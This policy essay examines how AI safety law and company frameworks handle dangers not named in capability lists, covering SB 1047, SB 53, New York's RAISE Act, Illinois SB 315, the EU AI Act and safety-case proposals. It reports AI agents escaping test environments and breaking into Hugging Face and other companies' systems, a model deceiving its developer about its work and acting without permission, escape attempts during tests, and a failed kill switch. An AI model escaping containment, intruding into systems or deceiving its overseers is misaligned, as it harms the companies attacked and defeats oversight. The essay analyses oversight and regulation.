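OpenAI tried to isolate the models and monitored some of its internal work, though the thresholds required neither. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which the company considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

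Google's framework would probably not have closed the gap. Its level for evading oversight requires safeguards for high-risk internal deployment but not for further development. Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for internal use, and that definition doesn't clearly include a test.

Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which its models reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission during evaluations. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed only as a subject for investigation.

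*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a critic's account of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later retreated from. Misconfiguration explains how the models got out of their test environments, but not why they then broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers isolation and monitoring during training and evaluations.

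### Changes after the summer

OpenAI first stopped the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one under tighter controls. By 18 August, less than five weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

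That is faster than most of the regulators described earlier, but a company set these rules itself and could withdraw them. They therefore don't count as a binding control, so the time to control had not yet ended.

OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company now wants to train its most advanced models without live internet access. No new framework appeared among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November, so the company had changed its practice before updating its list.

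It is also unclear who will maintain the list. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The case for named thresholds

OpenAI's next model, Astra, shows how a named threshold can lead a company to restrict its own work. On 7 August the company said that, based on early tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It applied its strictest security requirements to work on the model, and many tasks remained paused until they met those requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. OpenAI had published the definition of Critical in April 2025, long before it had a reason to argue that Astra fell below it. The July break-in also put pressure on the company to act, so the threshold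 only partly explains its response.

Outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold. Critics could object when OpenAI removed persuasion from its list and when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because both had been in writing. A company that had promised only to behave responsibly could have made the same changes without anyone noticing. Written thresholds also make it possible to compare companies, as METR did in its survey of twelve companies' policies. Developers can also use them to know where they stand, which Anthropic did not know when the government restricted Claude Fable 5.

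Naming a few dangers also makes serious testing possible. A team with 1,000 hours before a release can spend 250 on each of four dangers or 25 on each of forty, and 25 hours is too short for a good study of manipulation with human participants. Without a list, the team might do forty superficial checks and miss the most important danger.

### The case against

The same concentration draws effort away from unexpected dangers. For example, OpenAI monitored the work it thought riskiest and missed the agents that escaped. But this is evidence about setting priorities in general more than about lists of capabilities, because a company under a general duty would also have had to decide what to monitor first.

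A more serious problem for the lists is that a capability threshold measures what a model can do, while the harm in July also depended on what the models tended to do, how well OpenAI had contained them and how they worked together. Testing one model alone would not have shown what several could do together, much as separate equipment checks did not reveal the danger on Piper Alpha.

The levels are also much less precise than they look. California's solvent limit is 5 ppm, which an inspector can measure. Google's cyber level depends on harm at "severe scale", with no figure given. Such a threshold leaves out hazards that aren't on it, as any list does, but lacks the clarity that usually makes a list worth having. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside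 accountability.

Competition weakens the commitments further. Fortune reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, which may add little danger when a similar model is already available, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

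One response is to let outsiders look for dangers the company has not listed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and systems, partly so they can find failures it had not anticipated. The arrangement's success will depend on whether OpenAI acts on what they find.

Thresholds can also be based on general ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that would require companies to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set limit. The limits would be based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that typically gives the correct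 next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

Such a limit would apply even if nobody had named what was dangerous about the model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show which safeguards a model needs, so a company whose model reached the limit would still have to decide which dangers to check for.

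## General safety duties in AI law

The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's legislature replaced the text of its bill within a year of passing it. Both states instead enacted laws that require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already did voluntarily.

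### California

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), from the California Legislature, combined a general duty with a short list of harms. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before releasing one, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against *critical harm*. The developer could not release the model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm.

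The bill named three critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

It then added a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

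SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release before any injury occurred, whereas ordinary negligence law mostly operates afterward. Fines would have applied only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, and the maximum would have risen with the model's computing cost. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

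Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then convened a group of experts, and the legislature turned some of their recommendations into SB 53. The Center for AI Safety calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

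SB 53 kept the computing threshold and dropped the duty. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things:

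- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list has no catch-all. SB 53 uses the phrase "due care" only in the legislature's opening statement of intent, which creates no duty. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report required information, making misleading statements, or departing from its own framework, but the law does not forbid it to release a dangerous model.

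The list may also be slow to change. A state department must advise each year on whether the definitions of covered models and companies are out of date, but the review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. If a new kind of danger appears, the legislature has to notice it and amend the law.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, resembled SB 1047 without the catch-all. It set an open-ended safety standard but limited the kinds of danger it covered. A large developer could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, caused by a listed type of weapon or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person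 did it.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its text with California's. The compromise largely did so. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article, including the bar on deployment, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York did create an office that can write rules and add reporting requirements. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

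Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on the same template. SB 315's main addition to that template is a yearly independent audit, required from January 2028. A draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow (California State Assembly's *SB 53*), but the enacted version does not.

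The law firm Akerman explains that auditors under the Illinois law will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and that the law does not, on its face, let the state decide which models are good or bad. An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully follows a poor framework, whereas HSE could reject an oil platform's safety case itself.

The European Union came closest to enacting a general duty. Article 55 of its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act defines *systemic risk* by its reach and effects, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole, rather than by a list of dangers. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks,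 loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

Companies may treat the four named risks as the whole duty, as happened with the more specific guidance under England's building regulations before the Grenfell fire. But a developer that ignored a risk outside those four would still be breaking the law, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

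### A blackout nobody named

An invented example shows how much these differences matter. A developer sells AI agents that control heating and batteries in 200,000 buildings. When staff feed the agents a faulty electricity price in an internal test, every copy switches on 5 kilowatts of equipment at the same moment. That adds 1,000 megawatts of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the simulated grid fails. A real failure on a winter night could kill hundreds of people. Yet no agent has attacked anything, escaped control or done anything that would be a crime if a person did it.

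| Law | Main duty | Dangers covered | The blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care; do not release at unreasonable risk | Three named harms and a catch-all | Covered, if as severe as the named harms |
| New York RAISE Act, first text (replaced) | Do not deploy at unreasonable risk | Two named kinds of harm | Probably not covered |
| California SB 53, New York as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and follow it | Three named kinds of conduct | Not covered |
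| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Any risk that meets a broad definition | Probably covered |

The EU entry is uncertain because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the developer could argue that a simple thermostat program might make the same mistake.

Under the three state laws, the developer could release the agents without disclosing the test. It would still face negligence claims if the blackout happened, since these laws leave other legal duties in place. But families would sue after the deaths, and the frontier AI laws would have given no official the power to prevent those deaths.

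### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The vetoed and replaced bills required developers to report warning signs, whereas the laws that followed mostly wait for harm.

| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of weights, critical failure of controls, or misuse, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | No |
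| RAISE Act, first text | Much the same events, if they provide evidence of increased risk | 72 hours | No |
| SB 53 | Injury from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; injury from loss of control; some deception by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, except for deception |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, except for deception |
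| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Generally yes |

Illinois has the same deadlines as New York, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

A developer has to report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is a narrow exception for deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is partly sensible, because otherwise a company would have to file a report whenever a test elicited such deception. But the most careful testers may find the clearest evidence of danger in evaluations whose results they need not report promptly.

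The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which caused no reported deaths or injuries, shows how the two approaches differ. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because technical controls had failed and the failure plausibly raised the risk of a serious cyberattack. Lawyers could argue either way about whether SB 53 requires a report, because that depends on whether the agents used deception against OpenAI and whether a test of hacking was "designed to elicit" that deception. Consumer product companies have a simpler duty, since they must report a dangerous defect even if nobody has been hurt.

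Officials can learn of test results in other ways. California requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. Both duties use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so neither would require a developer to disclose the blackout test.

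An employee might report it instead. SB 1047 would have protected staff who told the attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. SB 53 protects only staff who work on critical safety incidents, and only when they report a listed catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Anyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that an employer has broken the law, and the employer in the blackout example may not have done so.

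### The recognized hazard test applied to AI

The general duty clause in American workplace law is another way to judge the blackout. The clause protects only employees, so this thought experiment assumes a version that also protects the public.

The developer would not breach any duty while the danger stayed in a simulation, because nobody would be exposed to it. People would be exposed once customers installed the agents, or earlier if a test involved real equipment.

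Recognition would then be easy to prove, because this developer's own test report shows that it knew of the hazard, just as SeaWorld's incident reports showed that SeaWorld knew. This would be true even though no published framework mentions blackouts.

The duty would be harder to enforce against a second developer that sells similar agents but has never run the test. OSHA, or whichever agency enforced the rule, would have to show that the industry knew of the danger. It could use published test results, a near miss at any company, guidance from a standards body or testimony that other developers routinely check for synchronised behaviour. The second developer would reply that none of its competitors' frameworks lists the danger, and that reply might succeed if the first developer had kept its test secret.

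A court would also have to decide which industry the agents' makers belong to. Engineers who run power grids have long known that too much equipment switching on at once can overload a network. The hazard is therefore well recognized if the makers belong to the electricity business, but it may be new if they belong to the AI business. General-purpose models will often raise this problem because they bring their developers into trades whose dangers others understand better.

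SB 1047 included a similar comparison. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether its safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models. This can identify a company that lags behind its peers, but not a precaution that the whole industry has missed. The bill therefore made the comparison relevant but not conclusive. American negligence law has long taken the same view. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

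The severity element would be easier to prove. OSHA generally has to show that an accident would probably kill or seriously injure somebody if it happened, not that the accident is likely, so a winter blackout would qualify.

The court would also need a feasible remedy, and here each agent could wait for a random interval before switching equipment on. If this spread the extra 1,000 megawatts evenly over 20 minutes, demand would rise by about 50 megawatts a minute, which gives grid operators time to respond. An expert could test the fix in the simulation that revealed the problem, and the fix would cost the developer very little.

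Other dangers have no such fix. If the test had shown that the model sometimes sabotages work it disagrees with, and nobody knew how to train this out, the only certain remedy would be to keep the model off the market. If OSHA required that, it would face Kavanaugh's objection to forbidding the product itself. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act avoided this objection by stating that a model posing an unreasonable risk must not be released. This is a considerable advantage over the workplace clause, because AI developers often find a problem before they know how to fix it.

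SB 1047 also removed the advantage that the recognized hazard test gives to companies that never look for dangers. It required every covered developer to assess, before release, whether its model could cause critical harm, so failing to do so would itself have been a violation.

### Principles first

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI law should begin with general duties and become more specific later. A principle might be that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule might prescribe a particular protocol for testing them. They recommend that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow such principles, have regulators and third parties oversee compliance closely, and urgently build regulators' capacity. A few requirements could be rules from the start, and policymakers would add more rules as practice matured.

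They give this advice on the assumption that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have interests that differ from the public's. They also assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

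The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. An agency that lacks the expertise to write a good rule may also be unable to recognise a bad safety argument, as happened when the Ministry of Defence accepted the Nimrod's safety case. The plan therefore depends on the regulatory capacity that Schuett and colleagues call for. If a government adopted the principles but postponed the hiring, it would get something like the offshore regime before Piper Alpha, where a general duty applied but almost nobody enforced it.

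The American states have followed a different sequence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. Like Schuett and colleagues' approach, this postpones detailed rules until people know more, but it sets no principle to apply in the meantime. If the blackout danger appeared before those rules arrived, Schuett and colleagues' approach would require the developer to address it, while under California's it might not even come to light.

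### Who judges the developer

The main objection to a vague duty is that developers end up judging themselves. Before each release, the company deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" will usually have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and have competitors close behind. Prosecutors could challenge the decision later, but they would depend heavily on the company's own tests.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this complaint about the state laws in its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, even though the laws are based on lists. ARI argues that if companies define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards". The criticism is fair, because SB 53 names the catastrophes but lets each developer set the threshold at which its safeguards begin, and no official has to approve that threshold.

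ARI wants federal law to name five areas of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. A regulator could add to these but not remove any, so it could not drop manipulation as OpenAI did in 2025. The regulator would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle, and no revision could reduce the public's protection. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework, as the Illinois auditors will, and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would never let private auditors decide whether a framework is good enough.

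ARI's plan and Schuett and colleagues' both depend on officials who can assess whether a company's practices are adequate, but the two differ on whether those officials can already write binding minimum standards. ARI would make the standards easier to write by having the regulator draw on developers' existing practices and independent research. That should work for biological weapons and cyberattacks, for which companies have years of tests, but less well for manipulation, which Google still calls exploratory.

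ARI proposes emergency orders for dangers that the standards miss. Senior officials could immediately halt development or withdraw a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order of 12 June 2026 restricted Claude Fable 5 until 30 June. Under ARI's proposal, it would have expired on 15 June unless the Commerce Department had gone to court with its evidence.

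An emergency order could stop the blackout agents just before their release if an examiner saw the simulation and believed it. It would be much less useful against a harm that builds up slowly, like the popcorn workers' lung disease, because officials could seldom show that severe harm was imminent. To address such a danger, the regulator would have to revise its standards or add a sixth area of risk. A standing duty of reasonable care would cover the danger from the start, though someone would still have to enforce that duty.

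When ARI published its blueprint, Congress was considering several bills, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each proposed a federal law. A federal statute could displace the state laws, but all three states have also prepared for one that leaves theirs in force. Developers could then meet at least the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal one. Illinois would also allow this for risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

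## How far the precedents carry over to AI

Congress could copy the state laws or supplement their lists with a general duty. The record of factories, reactors and oil platforms should influence that choice only as far as AI resembles them.

### An argument in four premises

The argument for adding a duty has four premises:

1. New dangers will appear faster than anybody amends the lists.
2. A general duty covers dangers that a list leaves out.
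3. Developers can recognize such dangers before they do serious harm.
4. Somebody outside the company can judge whether it has met the duty.

If all four are true, AI capability thresholds need a general safety duty behind them.

Some evidence suggests that lists fall behind. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August 2026, sixteen months after last revising its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were out of date. Legislatures will probably be slower. But OpenAI changed its monitoring within five weeks of the news of the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for a new framework. The dangers may also be less new than the premise assumes. Developers have listed weapons and cyberattacks since 2023, and the break-in was a cyberattack, though by an unexpected route. Nobody has counted how often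 a wholly new danger appears. The premise is more plausible for statutes than for company policies, and for new routes to listed dangers than for new dangers.

Almost by definition, a general duty covers hazards that a list omits, but this coverage may not achieve much. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, compares developers to people crossing a minefield. They need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those they can't yet detect. MIRI finds that most company frameworks attempt the first task and do it better than the other two. A general duty makes a company answerable for hazards it failed to detect, which gives it a reason to look for them but doesn't show it how to avoid them. For example, popcorn workers breathed diacetyl for years even though the US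 general duty clause covered it.

It is less certain whether developers can recognize unlisted dangers in time. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Neither fault has a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI acted on a danger that was not on its list. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. A company has less reason to look for faults that harm only people who don't use its products.

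Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. At that rate, a developer that did only 100 runs would have a 22% chance of seeing no attempts. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions, even 10,000 test runs have a 37% chance of missing it, yet it would happen about a thousand times a day across ten million daily sessions. These calculations assume that testers would recognize the misbehaviour and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Neither is certain, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

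Outsiders can find things that a company has missed. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The next month OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, investigating whether its models could covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. As thezvi points out, this is less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

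Judging whether a company's precautions were adequate is also harder than finding a vulnerability, because it requires an agreed standard. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wants international standards to provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which suggests that such definitions don't yet exist. OpenAI has published perplexity figures as a basis for common limits, but even these come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify them.

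### Boilers and tainted meat

Two much older American precedents seem to support opposite conclusions. In 1838, after a series of boiler explosions, Congress required inspectors to check that steamboats had sound hulls and safe engines and boilers. Boats also had to carry "suitable" lifeboats. Congress did not define these standards, and local judges appointed the inspectors, some of whom had doubtful qualifications. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died.

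A month later Congress passed a much more detailed law that listed the permitted boiler materials, prescribed a pressure test and required a set number of lifeboats. But enforcement remained local, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, killing an estimated 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service with uniform qualifications for inspectors.

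One could conclude from the steamboat laws that AI law should be specific from the start and have a central, expert regulator. Piper Alpha and the Nimrod also support having such a regulator, since in both cases nobody competent checked the operator's work. Starting with specific rules, however, conflicts with Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles. Detailed rules work best for dangers that are frequent and well known, as boiler explosions were. The steamboat laws therefore offer little evidence about how to regulate a danger that nobody expected.

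Food and drug law is more relevant to that question. In 1906 Congress put federal inspectors in slaughterhouses to stop the sale of tainted meat, but for medicines it mainly required truthful labels. It left out cosmetics and medical devices, and companies did not have to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. Officials could seize the drug only because its label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress extended the law to cosmetics and devices and required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This made companies responsible for addressing dangers the law had not named, much as a safety case does.

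Acting early can also go wrong. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but it also applied to the cars of about one ton that appeared later, and the restrictions were not scrapped until 1896. This is a stronger argument against early detailed rules than against an early general duty, since a duty to drive with reasonable care would have suited both kinds of vehicle.

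### How AI differs

Steamboat and drug law improved only after repeated disasters. AI differs from the older industries in several ways that affect how well enumerated hazard lists or general safety duties would work.

| Difference | What it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no fixed use | Both | Nobody can list every use, and no company can analyse every setting |
| Models change rapidly | Mainly lists | Entries go out of date, though industry customs that give a duty its meaning also need time to form |
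| There is little accident history | Mainly duties | Proof that a hazard is recognized often comes from earlier accidents |
| There are few independent experts | Mainly duties | Somebody has to judge what the duty required in each case |
| The first accident may be too late to learn from | Both | Governments often amend lists, and enforce duties, only after people are hurt |

Capability thresholds partly avoid the problem of open-ended use. A developer can test whether a model can help make a weapon without predicting who will ask for it. The tests don't cover harm from an ordinary ability in an unexpected setting, such as the city blackout that the heating agents could cause.

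The accident history is also growing. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Singh. SeaWorld's incident reports showed that evidence of a hazard can count even without deaths. A developer could therefore hardly claim now that nobody in its industry knew agents might break out of tests. These incidents are of little use as evidence about other kinds of danger.

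A precise list should require fewer experts than a general duty, but current AI thresholds are too vague to offer much of this advantage.

The most important limit on these precedents is that the first serious AI accident might be irreversible. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's major launches, left the company in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that it relied too much on trial and error. Nuclear power and aviation learned from disasters, but Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. If Robinson is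 even possibly right, a safety duty that officials enforce only after an accident is a poor safeguard, as is a hazard list that they extend only after one. Either would need controls that apply before a dangerous step, which safety cases are supposed to provide.

### Proposals for AI safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers write a safety case for each advanced system before a major decision such as releasing it. The case sets out the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. An independent reviewer would examine the case, and a board or regulator would then use it to decide. Everyone starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer has to argue that the system is safe, and showing that it followed good procedures is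 not enough.

In their worked sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No developer could show from its record that the chance is lower, since 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The sketch therefore relies on an *inability argument*, which holds that the system couldn't cause such harm even if it tried. Experts choose capability "red lines", and tests show that the system has not crossed them. The case expires once the system has used up a safety margin, for example when further training exceeds 10% of the original training computation.

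This safety case, then, also rests on an enumerated list. If nobody drew a red line for synchronised electricity demand, the blackout agents would pass. But Buhl and colleagues say that a developer must also justify its safety framework by explaining why a system below the thresholds is safe enough, so a reviewer could ask why the list contains these dangers and no others. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

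*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes alternatives to the inability argument. A developer might argue that its controls would contain a capable model, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. These arguments rely less on naming each catastrophe in advance, but they need evidence that the controls will hold or that the model will behave well in untested situations.

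*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. The paper comes from the University of York, where much of the work on conventional safety cases began. Its main objection is that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because test aircraft didn't crash. AI developers, according to the paper, test a finished model and call it safe when they can't find a problem. The paper calls for work on hazards to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. Otherwise a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

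The July break-in supports them because it happened during testing, before any decision to release the model. But their method also begins by identifying hazards, and AI researchers had already named the two in their example, help with weapons and models that conceal their real aims. Starting earlier gives developers more chances to notice a new hazard, but they may still miss it.

### OpenAI's training guidelines

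On 28 September 2026, OpenAI accepted much of this criticism in practice by calling for safety documents before frontier training runs continue. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the checks on the safety documents. A colleague who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check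 the claims. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start its procedure for pausing all affected runs.

By November, OpenAI required every research job in which agents use a model to be linked to an approved safety case, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). A central system checks whether each job may continue and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. However, OpenAI approves its own cases, and no equivalent of HSE can reject them. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines also exclude deployment, though OpenAI reviews that stage separately.

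### A danger nobody has named

A safety case can't show that an unnamed danger is absent, but it can show how hard people looked for one. The dissent helps here because its author's job is to find what the training team missed, which is close to what Leveson wanted. A safety case can also show that some protections don't depend on what causes a problem. For example, a model with no internet access can't attack a hospital or a power station over the internet, whatever led it to try.

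Such protections can also fail. Robinson cites an incident in which, according to Tom's Hardware, a "kill switch" did not stop an agent. Automatic shutdown also needs a trigger, and 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require monitoring that catches *known* types of misaligned behaviour. A job that does harm in some other way may keep running. thezvi worried about "the enumeration pattern" in the guidelines and doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

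The blackout agents would be a hard test because they would become dangerous only when customers installed them. During training, good containment would keep them away from the real electricity grid, and they would do nothing that a monitor was likely to flag. A dissenting colleague, especially one who knew something about power grids, might ask what would happen if every copy acted at once. A safety case at least gives somebody the job of asking such questions, and a regulator with the power to reject the case could insist on an answer before release.
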